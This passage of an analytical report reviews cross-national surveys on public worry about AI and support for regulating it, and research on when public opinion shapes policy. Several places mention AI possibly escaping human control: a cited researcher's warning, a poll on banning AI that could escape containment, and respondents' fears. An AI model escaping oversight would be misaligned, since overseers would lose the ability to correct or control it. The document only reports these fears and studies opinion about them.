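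South Korea's low figure has a different cause. While 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, 61% were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any country. Together, 77% were at least as concerned as they were excited, compared with 85% in Britain and 88% in the United States. On this measure, the gap between South Korea and the United States falls from 34 percentage points to 11. Japan's total, 83%, is even closer to those of Britain and the United States. South Koreans may well have mixed feelings, or they may be readier than Americans to choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Either way, it would be wrong to call them unworried.

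### Who fears losing control of AI?

Much of the worry in these surveys is about ordinary harms. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a newer Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by Politico, reports that Americans' growing worries in June included AI's use of resources, its ability to automate jobs and its potential to spread misinformation. *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (Crónica, 2026), a Mexican report on the Gallup survey, says that even among daily users, no more than half in Britain, the United States, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands trusted the information AI gave them.

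The best evidence on extreme risk is a poll for Politico. Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany) from 13 to 15 September 2026. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That total combines three answers, ranging from "moderate", which an average of 26% chose, to almost certain, which an average of 12% chose. Without the "moderate" answers, the total falls to roughly a third. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so people may choose it for risks as different as one in a hundred and one in three.

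The poll also asked people whether they would rather pause AI or develop it further. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country preferred to continue for the sake of significant benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same Politico article, reports that a majority wanted a pause. topontiki.gr more accurately calls it a relative majority, because support passed half only in Britain, where the true figure could be just under half given a margin of error of about two points. The pause option also combined two opinions, that AI is already good enough and that a pause would reduce the risks, so no answer fitted people who think today's AI is poor but dangerous.

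In several countries, more people accepted than rejected their country falling behind others on AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. The question included a downside to caution, but a mild one, because "falling behind" is abstract and the wording did not mention lost jobs, lower wages or a weaker army.

The timing probably raised these figures. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) recounts that on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that self-improving models could escape human control. Public First began interviewing five days later. Respondents who had just heard such warnings may have given gloomier answers than they would have a few months earlier or later. Without an earlier poll that used the same question in the same countries, nobody can tell how much the timing affected the results.

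All six countries are Western, so the poll cannot show whether people in China, India, Japan or South Korea have the same fear. Public First's June survey did include Japan, India, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam. GZERO Media lists loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common fears, alongside lost jobs and misuse, and says many respondents described AI that "takes control". But that finding combines 15 countries, so the fear could be common in Canada and rare in Vietnam. GlobeScan covered more of Asia, but it asked about "the dangers of artificial intelligence", which could mean anything from fraud to extinction.

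According to Crónica, 93% of respondents in China expected AI to help people in their country and to improve their own lives. This is strong evidence of enthusiasm for AI as people use it now, but very weak evidence that they dismiss the dangers of superintelligence, because a person can expect these benefits and still fear that a future system might escape control. Asking people in Shanghai or Seoul the question that Public First asked for Politico would allow a direct comparison.

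### Who took part, and how freely they answered

Online surveys leave out people who are not online, which matters little in Britain but a great deal in India or Nigeria. In poorer countries, the people they reach tend to be younger, better educated and more urban. These groups are usually the most excited about AI. In the Pew survey, people with less education were generally more concerned, and those who used the internet almost constantly were more excited than others. An online sample therefore tends to make a poorer country look more hopeful than it is. Young Indians' high score in the GlobeScan survey shows that this bias does not always determine the result.

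Crónica reports that Gallup asked its two questions about AI's future impact only to adults who knew that AI existed. In Malawi that was 12% of the population, or about 120 people in a sample of 1,000, so comparing Malawi with Britain means comparing an unusually well-informed minority with nearly everyone. Sources also disagree about what 36% of Americans told Gallup. Cave writes that they saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica writes that they expected it to harm people in their country. The figure should be checked against Gallup's own tables before being given much weight.

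Translation also adds uncertainty. "Nervous", "worried" and "concerned" differ in strength even in English, and a translator has to choose one word for each language. That choice alone could produce a five-point difference between two countries. It could hardly explain why 90% or more of people in China and Vietnam expect AI to improve daily life, while far fewer Americans do.

A more serious doubt about China is whether people felt free to answer honestly. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national project, and respondents may not want to sound critical of it to a stranger. Vietnam, the other country with over 90%, is also a one-party state. Such caution probably inflates both countries' figures somewhat, but results from elsewhere give reason to doubt that it explains most of the optimism. Egypt's government also tolerates little criticism, yet Egypt was one of only three places in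 Gallup's survey, along with Palestine and the United States, where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. People in Israel, who criticise their governments freely, were also among the most optimistic, with 69% giving positive answers to both of Gallup's questions.

Dreksler and colleagues warned against generalising from North American and European findings to other regions. The same caution applies within regions. Gallup's seven rich Western countries were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands, and English is an official or the main language in all but the Netherlands. The group did not include Germany, France, Italy or Spain. The "worried West" that Gallup's senior scientist describes may largely be the English-speaking world.

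### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%) and lowest in Greece (22%). Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it. In the 30-country edition of the Ipsos survey, a similar average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data.

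These answers mostly reflect trust in government in general. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so many of the 89% who trusted their government to regulate AI must have known nothing about it. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Pew asked in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office.

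Trust in foreign regulators matters to countries such as Britain that depend on technology from abroad. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In 19 countries, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust China. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties were more likely than others to trust the United States and less likely to trust the EU. A British party that wants to use American rules would therefore be relying on a regulator that most foreign publics distrust, though its own voters might not share that distrust.

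Support for a new regulator follows a different pattern from worry. Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed 11 countries in spring 2024 and found a majority in each for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support was about 60% in Italy and South Korea and more than 80% in Britain. Yet in Pew's survey a year later, Italians and Americans were the most worried and South Koreans the least. Italians were also among the EU publics that least trusted the EU to regulate AI. People who fear a technology but think their institutions are incompetent may see little point in creating a new regulator. If so, a government may face less demand for one from a worried public than from a calmer public that trusts its institutions.

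### Why some countries are more hopeful

Income is the most popular explanation for these differences, but it only partly explains them. Public First found the most pessimism in rich countries and the most optimism in developing ones. But in Pew's survey, Kenya and Sweden had the same share of mainly concerned people, 31%, although Sweden is many times richer. Brazil is poorer than Japan and Germany but was much more worried (48%, compared with 28% and 29%). Singapore is richer than Britain and far more optimistic, with 83% of Gallup's respondents there expecting AI to improve their daily lives. Crónica lists three poor countries, Afghanistan, Malawi and Bangladesh, among the least optimistic.

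People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. In Pew's data, the correlation between a country's economic output per person and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But having heard a lot does not seem to make people worried. Young adults had heard more than older ones in virtually every country and were generally less concerned. AI use doesn't explain the differences between countries either. Cave reports that the heaviest users were the least anxious in almost every country Gallup polled, but the United States has about twice Vietnam's share of daily users, 23% against 12%, and is much more worried. Even among Americans who used AI every day, 68% were worried, well above the 41% across all countries who felt worried, sad or angry.

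Job exposure to AI is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. AI can do more of the work in a British office than in a Vietnamese factory, and Vietnamese workers also cost less to employ. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, told The New York Times that workers there were still cost-competitive with AI agents and that people were mostly excited. Sacchi and Buzzelli provide more systematic evidence that jobs shape opinion. They described different consequences of workplace AI to respondents and found that demand for strict regulation was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit. Demand fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This held across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

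Singapore again doesn't fit the pattern, because its economy depends on the finance and office jobs that AI threatens. Pessimism about jobs also extends beyond the West. Lippert found that across the 37 countries as a whole, more people expected job losses than job growth. Concern may depend more on whether people expect the economy to gain enough to make up for lost jobs. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be the most confident that it would help their economies. But people who like AI will probably answer both questions hopefully, so one belief need not cause the other.

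News coverage could also explain the pattern, especially the high level of worry in English-speaking countries. Many of the loudest warnings come from people at American companies, and British and Canadian readers can read them without translation. Governments also influence how people see AI. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, told The New York Times that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She added that this did not necessarily mean they were unconcerned about catastrophic risks. However, the warnings of September 2026 cannot have caused the difference between countries, because Pew found Americans three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned in 2025. Growing coverage has not made everyone more worried either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)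 notes that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Italians, Greeks and Brazilians were also as worried as Australians, although they do not get most of their news in English. A proper test would compare what newspapers in each country published with later changes in opinion there.

Trust in government is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. India and Israel have high trust and little worry, while Greece has the lowest trust and a great deal of worry. The pattern also appears within the EU, where differences in income and culture are smaller. Pew found that trust in the EU to regulate AI was highest in Germany and the Netherlands,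 where 29% and 34% of people, respectively, were mainly concerned about AI. Trust was lowest in France (35% mainly concerned), Poland (37%), Greece (47%) and Italy (50%). The French and the Dutch differ by only one point, so the pattern depends heavily on Greece and Italy.

Even if trust in government and concern about AI are linked, it is unclear which affects the other. People who trust their government may worry less because they expect it to deal with the dangers. But people who are excited about AI may also see little risk, and so find it easy to trust whoever is in charge. Poushter and colleagues found that enthusiasts were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate AI, which fits both explanations. The United States could provide a test, because supporters of each party tend to trust American institutions more when their party holds the presidency. If trust reduces worry,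 Democrats should worry less about AI after their party wins the White House, and Republicans should worry more, even if the technology and the laws stay the same.

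## What do people want governments to do about AI?

Most people want governments to regulate AI. In Britain, Germany and the United States, they also clearly prefer rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation. Large majorities in Britain support specific measures, such as compulsory testing and a regulator with legal powers. The direction of these answers hardly varies between surveys, but the size of the majority depends on the alternatives respondents are offered. Many people also approve of institutions they know nothing about.

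### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between different kinds of AI rules. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults online in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents first rated how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, all above the midpoint of 4.

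The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. The random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature changed the share of people choosing a proposal.

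| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

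The figures are in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

The aim of a proposal mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules or where they applied. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the evidence is firm for only five, because the effect in China and India could be due to chance. Chinese respondents cared much more about whether the government or companies made the rules. They also preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones, so people in the two countries that dominate AI were the least keen on international control.

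These effects understate how often people chose safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. If p is the share of people who pick the safety proposal when the aims differ, the effect in the table equals 0.57 × (2p − 1), so p is about 70% in Britain, 61% across all seven countries and 51% in China. Careless answers probably bring these figures closer to 50%. In the survey, 39% of people failed a check of whether they were reading the questions, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

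Respondents who wanted safety sometimes had to accept rules written by companies to get it. A yes/no question could not have produced this result, because almost anyone will agree that AI should be safe when there is no trade-off. The format also avoids acquiescence bias. On average, respondents mildly favoured every combination of rules, though they preferred some to others. On the 7-point scale, the least popular combination (innovation, companies, national) averaged about 4.5, and the most popular (safety, government, international) about 4.8.

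Respondents seem to have preferred safety before they took the survey, but to have formed their preference for government as the regulator during it. The safety effect was about as large in the first three pairs of proposals as in later ones. The government effect grew after the first three pairs, and the published figures imply that it started at less than one point. Many people may have had no view on who should regulate AI until they had compared several proposals.

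The experiment is better evidence of public opinion on regulation in general than on AI safety policy. It did not cover testing of frontier models. Every option was a form of regulation, so respondents could not choose to leave AI unregulated. The safety proposals also came without any stated downsides, such as higher prices or fewer jobs.

### British support for specific measures

The most detailed figures on frontier AI come from a campaign group, ControlAI, whose *2025 Poll Results* (2025) summarises a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. The survey found 87% support for a safety regime for AI development, 82% for compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI, 76% for monitoring large computer clusters, 74% for making AISI a regulator and 71% for a licensing system. Support for bans ranged from 75% for AI that could escape the system containing it to 60% for AI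 smarter than humans.

ControlAI campaigns for these measures, and its summary omits the share who answered "don't know". It also omits the wording of the questions, so readers cannot tell whether they mentioned any drawbacks. The results suggest that people support general aims more than specific measures. Support for a licensing system was 16 points lower than for a safety regime, although licensing is one form of safety regime. Similarly, 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, but only 60% favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans.

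For *UK Compass* (Diffusion and CPS Insights, 2026), YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025, asking them to choose between two opposed positions on each of six subjects.

| More protective position | Chose it | Of whom strongly | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI, not voluntary safety by companies | 78% | 44% | 10% | 11% |
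| Creators' permission and payment for AI training, not easier access for companies | 70% | 36% | 17% | 14% |
| American AI makes Britain too dependent, not more competitive | 69% | 31% | 15% | 16% |
| Tighter limits on children's use of AI, not early preparation for a digital world | 67% | 31% | 23% | 11% |
| No national digital identity, despite simpler access to services | 51% | 30% | 35% | 14% |
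| No sharing of anonymised health data with companies, despite possible new treatments | 48% | 27% | 41% | 11% |

The "strongly" figures are shares of all respondents, so fewer than half held the protective view strongly on any subject. The protective view had its largest majority when the alternative was to trust AI companies. When the alternative offered ordinary people something concrete, such as simpler access to services or new treatments, the majority shrank to 51% or disappeared. This is probably the best British evidence on how a real trade-off affects support for caution, although digital identity and health records raise privacy worries that frontier AI does not.

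In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% held both views. Distrust may reduce demand for a regulator in some countries, as the Italian figures suggested, but it has not done so in Britain.

The public knows much less about the institution that would use these powers. When *UK Compass* asked how favourably people saw AISI, 54% had no opinion. If the same people had answered ControlAI's poll, at least 28% would have backed making AISI a regulator while having no opinion of it. Independent regulators in general were the most popular institutions in the survey. People seem to like the idea of an independent regulator, and may not mind much which body it is.

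### What happens when the question changes

Support for strict AI rules in an Australian survey depended on whether people were offered a middle option. Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Given three approaches, 36% chose strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation, 53% chose a balance between protection and innovation, and 5% chose minimal rules. The pollsters then asked the 53% which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding those answers brought strict rules to 69% and minimal rules to 22%, so the 69% includes many people who had first chosen a balance. On the three-way question, support for strict rules rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36% in January 2026.

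Only 9% of these Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. Yet after reading one sentence about the institute's aims, 57% expected it to be effective and 24% ineffective, while only 18% were unsure. Most of those who gave an opinion must have formed it on the spot, from a description that mentioned none of the institute's weaknesses. A "don't know" option therefore does not filter out everyone who has never thought about a policy.

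Support for AI safety can hold up when a poll question mentions a drawback, if people don't mind the drawback. *UK Compass* cites a September 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. In that poll, 89% wanted safety to take priority over speed, even if this slowed development. But 65% of the *UK Compass* sample thought AI was developing too fast, so many people would see slower development as a benefit. When people had to choose between a pause and significant benefits in Politico's poll, only 51% in Britain chose the pause.

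Naming a rival country can also raise support for developing AI domestically. Diffusion and CPS Insights randomly divided their sample into three groups and asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. The share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 53% when the question named no other country, 63% when it mentioned relying on American technology and 55% when it mentioned developing AI before China. The 10-point increase from mentioning American technology is too large to be chance. Diffusion and CPS Insights also claim that mentioning China backfires with Green voters, but the eight-point fall in their support is well within sampling error, because only about 6% of the sample had voted Green in 2024, or roughly 55 people in each group.

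Respondents also heard five recorded messages in random order and rated how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100. A message calling for an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7. One that promised growth and innovation scored 67.1, although its support fell in some groups once people had time to reflect. The gap is small, given that 78% had chosen government powers over voluntary safety and only 10% the reverse. But the growth message also promised clear rules, so nobody heard a message that simply opposed regulation, for example by arguing that it would destroy jobs or let China take the lead. Companies opposing a bill would make that argument, and these ratings don't measure how well public support would hold up against it.

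The message about keeping AI under human control, which is closest to the concerns behind AI safety policy, did worst while people were listening. It ended on 66.1, compared with 72.2 for the regulator message. In the focus groups that followed in April 2026, one participant called this kind of warning scaremongering and another said that people could just turn AI off. Most groups found the message more convincing after reflection, and the warnings of September 2026 may since have made it more familiar. Still, many people who want a strong regulator seem to want one for reasons other than the risk of losing control.

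### Do these preferences affect votes?

*UK Compass* claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", mainly because people who had left Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. This correlation does not show that worry about AI made them leave. People who abandon a governing party are often unhappy about many things, and someone who left Labour over immigration and also dislikes AI would fit the pattern. When respondents to the same survey chose the issues that mattered most, the share choosing AI was in the low single digits, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 23% for immigration.

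The paper suggests that trust in government determines which party worried voters move to, with those who have given up on the state choosing Reform and those who think it can still act choosing the Greens. Its own figures fit this poorly. In the most distrustful of its six attitude groups, only 3% trusted the government to control AI, yet 28% intended to vote Green and 25% Reform. Scotland had the largest swing to Reform of any region listed, at 21 points, compared with 11 points in the East Midlands, where more people had no trust at all in the government on AI.

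They also argue that politicians should fear supporters of regulation because these people are more politically active. In the same distrustful group, 57% had signed a petition in the past year, but the petitions could have been about any subject. Older people were more worried about AI in this survey and are more likely to vote in general, so the link between wanting regulation and voting may have little to do with AI.

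### A settled mandate or an easy answer?

The case for a settled mandate is that surveys with different sponsors and methods found similar results. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, yet its survey with Ipsos in June 2025 found that most UK adults thought government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. Lundgren and Tallberg, who had no campaign to promote and registered their main hypotheses in advance, found that Britons strongly preferred safety, with almost no difference between left and right. Opinium also found in September 2026 that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation.

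Support may also be growing. According to *UK Compass*, a survey series by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that British support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. *UK Compass* presents its own figure of 85% as the next step in that rise, but it asked a different question. It also cites a figure of 89% as part of the trend, but that figure measured support for putting safety before speed and predates the *UK Compass* survey.

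People may be giving the obvious answer to a question they rarely consider. There is good evidence for this: the Australians had just read about the institute they were judging, and the majority for caution shrinks when caution means giving up something useful. But if people were guessing, the British preference for safety would not have been so strong from the first pairs of proposals.

People in Britain seem to have firm views about priorities but loose views about policy. Most want safety to come first and do not want companies to police themselves, but they are much less sure which body should be in charge, what powers it needs and what they would give up for it. A government would be going against public opinion if it openly put growth ahead of safety, but it might face little protest if it quietly dropped a particular bill, because few people would know that the bill had existed.

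Politicians may also underestimate how much the public cares about safety. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. The first group was also more in favour of governments, rather than companies, making the rules. Many ministers, officials and technology executives belong to this group, so the people politicians consult may be less cautious about AI than their voters are.

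## When does public opinion change policy?

On the specific issues political scientists have studied, policy matches the majority's view about half to two-thirds of the time. The match is usually closer when the majority is large and the issue gets a lot of attention. Hardly any of this research is about AI, and much of it measures only whether opinion and policy agree, which can happen even when voters didn't influence the policy.

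### How opinion reaches policy

Voters' most obvious power is to replace politicians they disagree with. This changes policy on an issue only if the parties disagree about it and enough voters know where each party stands and care more about that than about everything else the parties offer. More than half of British adults have no opinion of AISI, so probably few of them know which party would give it more power.

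Politicians can also change course before an election because they expect voters to punish them. In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson found signs of both mechanisms in American policy. Politicians who anticipate punishment may act before voters become angry, but to do this they need to know what their constituents think.

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether New Mexico legislators vote differently when they learn what their constituents think. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session of the legislature, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they reported that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their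 constituents.

Legislators were chosen at random to receive the results, so this is better causal evidence than any comparison of polls and laws, but it comes from one short session in one small state. Legislators also talk to each other, so some who received nothing may have learned the results anyway, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. A 2014 reanalysis estimated that the true effect was nearly twice as large, but *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) reported that a coding error had made the results in two of the reanalysis's figures incorrect. The original finding does not depend on that estimate.

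Lundgren and Tallberg's results offer some evidence that British politicians underestimate how much their voters want safety to come first. If they do, constituency polling might change some politicians' positions. But the New Mexico legislators learned what people thought about a proposal they were about to vote on, and an MP can do much less with a poll about AI until a bill reaches the Commons.

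Parties also compete over issues. A party has reason to raise an issue if it expects to gain more votes than it loses, and its rivals then have to copy its position, oppose it or change the subject. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 came about partly this way. Friends of the Earth campaigned for a law with binding targets, David Cameron backed the idea while trying to improve the Conservatives' image, and the Labour government then introduced a bill. AI safety could follow the same path, but a policy's popularity can also remove the incentive to compete, because if every party promises to test frontier models, no voter has a reason to switch parties over that issue.

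The same campaign shows how interest groups use public opinion as leverage. A group has more influence over an MP when it can say that voters agree with it and that it will remind those voters of the issue before the election than when it only has an argument. ControlAI can quote its poll on compulsory testing to ministers even if most respondents had never thought about testing before YouGov asked. Companies can do the same with polls about jobs and growth, so public opinion may strengthen both sides of a dispute.

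### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that public demand for policy works in the same way:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount in place, and R is the public's demand for more. If R is negative, the public wants less. Suppose AI regulation could be scored from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict).

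| Situation | Preferred (P*) | Actual (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Parliament passes a law | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| An accident then makes people more cautious | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Parliament responds with very strict rules | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The people in this example want as much regulation after the law as before it, but their demand for more falls from 4 to 1. Similarly, if Parliament passed an AI law and the share of UK adults wanting more regulation fell from Opinium's 69% to 50%, the drop might only mean that the law had given some people what they wanted, though opponents could call it a backlash.

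Wlezien tested the model with annual surveys of whether Americans thought the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". Nobody had asked people how much spending they wanted, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a substitute measure for defence and expectations about the economy as one for social spending.

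Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% real increase in the money Congress approved for defence lowered net support for more defence spending by an estimated 2.7 percentage points. For five social programmes combined, the estimated fall was only 0.18 points. When Wlezien analysed those programmes separately, he found a reliable response only for welfare. The defence estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, though it changed little when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

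Wlezien attributed the difference to the information available to the public. News about the defence budget was easy to find, but people seemed to learn only in general terms whether the government had cut or expanded social programmes. AI safety policy probably resembles a single social programme more than it resembles defence. If ministers halved AISI's budget, few people would notice, and polls would show no new demand to restore it. People might also mistake a summit or a speech for a law, and demand for regulation would then fall even though the rules had not changed.

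*Degrees of Democracy* (2010), by Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, examined whether governments respond to the public, using data from the United States, Canada and Britain. It found that spending tended to follow public preferences, though how closely depended on the country and the policy area. In Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, an interview about their later work, Soroka accepted that research describing the public as uninformed was partly correct, but argued that the public as a whole still often responds sensibly when policy changes. This is possible because a well-informed minority can move the average while everyone else's answers stay much the same.

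The thermostatic model may not fit AI. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that it describes opinion on partisan issues. They use a second model for nonpartisan issues and a third for cultural shifts, in which values change over decades and opinion follows a long trend. British attitudes to AI differ little by party support, which suggests that the issue is nonpartisan for now. If the parties took opposite sides on an AI bill, British opinion might start to follow the thermostatic model more closely.

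### How often the majority gets its way

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) is the most cited review of the older research. He coded the results of studies from major journals and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained strong when researchers accounted for interest groups and political elites.

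Burstein warned that these results might not apply more widely, and they may overstate the effect of public opinion for two reasons. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. Pollsters also tend to ask about issues already in the news, where politicians have most reason to listen. *Democracy's Denominator* tried to avoid the second problem by starting from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, rather than from existing polls. Across that broader range, public opinion had little or no relationship with policy. Many technical questions in AI policy, such as who may inspect a model before release, resemble the issues in this broader range more than the subjects of famous polls.

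*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion and law on 39 policies in all 50 American states, using a statistical model to estimate each state's opinion from national surveys. Policy matched the majority's view 48% of the time, about as often as it would by chance. States still responded to their voters, since more liberal states had more liberal policies. But liberal states' policies were often more liberal than their residents wanted, and conservative states' policies were often more conservative.

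Policy matches majority opinion somewhat more often in Europe than in the American states. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, used surveys from 1998 to 2013 to examine 20 issues in 31 countries, from smoking bans in bars to military involvement in Afghanistan. Policy matched the majority in 63% of cases. They warned that their issues were not a random sample, because they could use only issues covered by international surveys. The 15-point gap with the American states may therefore partly reflect which issues each study included.

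Whether policy matched majority opinion depended much more on the issue than on the country. Policy on Afghanistan matched it in every country, but policy on alcohol warning labels for drivers and pregnant women did so in only 7%. Such labels are a protective measure that decides few people's votes and that an industry has reason to resist, which makes them a worrying precedent for AI safety rules. Of the political institutions tested, only the number of parliamentary chambers made a difference. The predicted chance of a match was 69% with one chamber and 57% with two. The lower figure would apply to Britain, but a single positive result among several tests could easily be luck.

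Surveys may misstate how people would vote, so Matsusaka (2024) used referendum results instead. In some American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has passed. Matsusaka compared how each district voted in these referendums with how its legislators had voted on the same law. Across 32 laws in nine states, 66% of the legislators' 4,094 votes matched the majority in their district. This figure probably understates agreement on ordinary legislation, because people are unlikely to collect signatures against a law that nobody opposes.

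Congruence and responsiveness can also point in opposite directions. Matsusaka (2025) describes the usual test of responsiveness, in which researchers estimate how legislators' votes change as support in their districts changes:

vote = α + β × support + error

Here α is the baseline, and β is responsiveness. If legislators ignored their constituents, β would be zero. Suppose that support for an AI law is 55%, 65% and 75% in three districts. If all three legislators vote for it, every vote is congruent, meaning that it matches what most constituents want, but β is zero because higher support makes no difference. If only the legislator from the 75% district votes for it, β is positive, although the other two don't vote as most of their constituents want. Since most people almost everywhere want AI regulated, a study comparing British constituencies could find no responsiveness even if every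 MP voted as constituents wished.

### Does attention make the difference?

Several studies suggest that politicians follow the majority more closely on issues that get attention. Rasmussen and colleagues found that policy was more likely to match majority opinion when an issue received more news coverage and when the majority was larger. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* updated Lax and Phillips' work with newer data and still found a gap between policy and majority opinion across the American states. But the match had improved on seven prominent health and immigration issues, and states were more likely to bring policy into line when opinion was more one-sided.

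Such studies sometimes measure media attention rather than public attention. Rasmussen and colleagues used the share of the *Financial Times*' European coverage devoted to each issue, though most voters, unlike ministers and executives, do not read that newspaper. They also tried the "most important problem" survey question, but considered it a poor measure because someone who names the environment may have no interest in plastic in landfill.

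Climate change is a useful comparison because many of its harms are also global and still to come. In *The importance of salience*, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) examined how public salience affects American states' adoption of climate policy, treating salience as having more than one aspect. Studies of this kind need to account for other causes, since states where people care more about the climate may also have stronger environmental groups and more sympathetic governors, either of which could produce the policy.

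*Public opinion on climate change* (2019) used a 2018 online survey to sort 787 people in the UK into five groups. The two largest groups were both convinced that climate change was happening, but one gave it low priority and the other was wary of government action. By then the Climate Change Act had been in force for ten years. A law can therefore survive even when many people who believe the problem is real have little interest in it, although the environment had been more prominent in British politics when Parliament passed the Act.

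It is also hard to tell whether public opinion caused a policy change, even when the two move together. If newspapers spend a month covering a dangerous chatbot, more people will name AI as a problem, and a minister may announce a review. But the minister may have responded only to the newspapers, or to the facts they reported. Governments also shape opinion. Rasmussen and colleagues measured opinion and policy at the same time, and acknowledged that either could have influenced the other.

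Timing can help separate these explanations. *Who Leads?* notes that changes in the issues Americans call most important correlate strongly with changes in the subjects of congressional hearings. To find out who moved first, the study tracked tweets from members of Congress and the public during 2013 and 2014. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after the analysis accounted for media coverage. But they followed their own supporters more than the public as a whole. The study measured what legislators talked about, not what they passed.

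### When few people are watching

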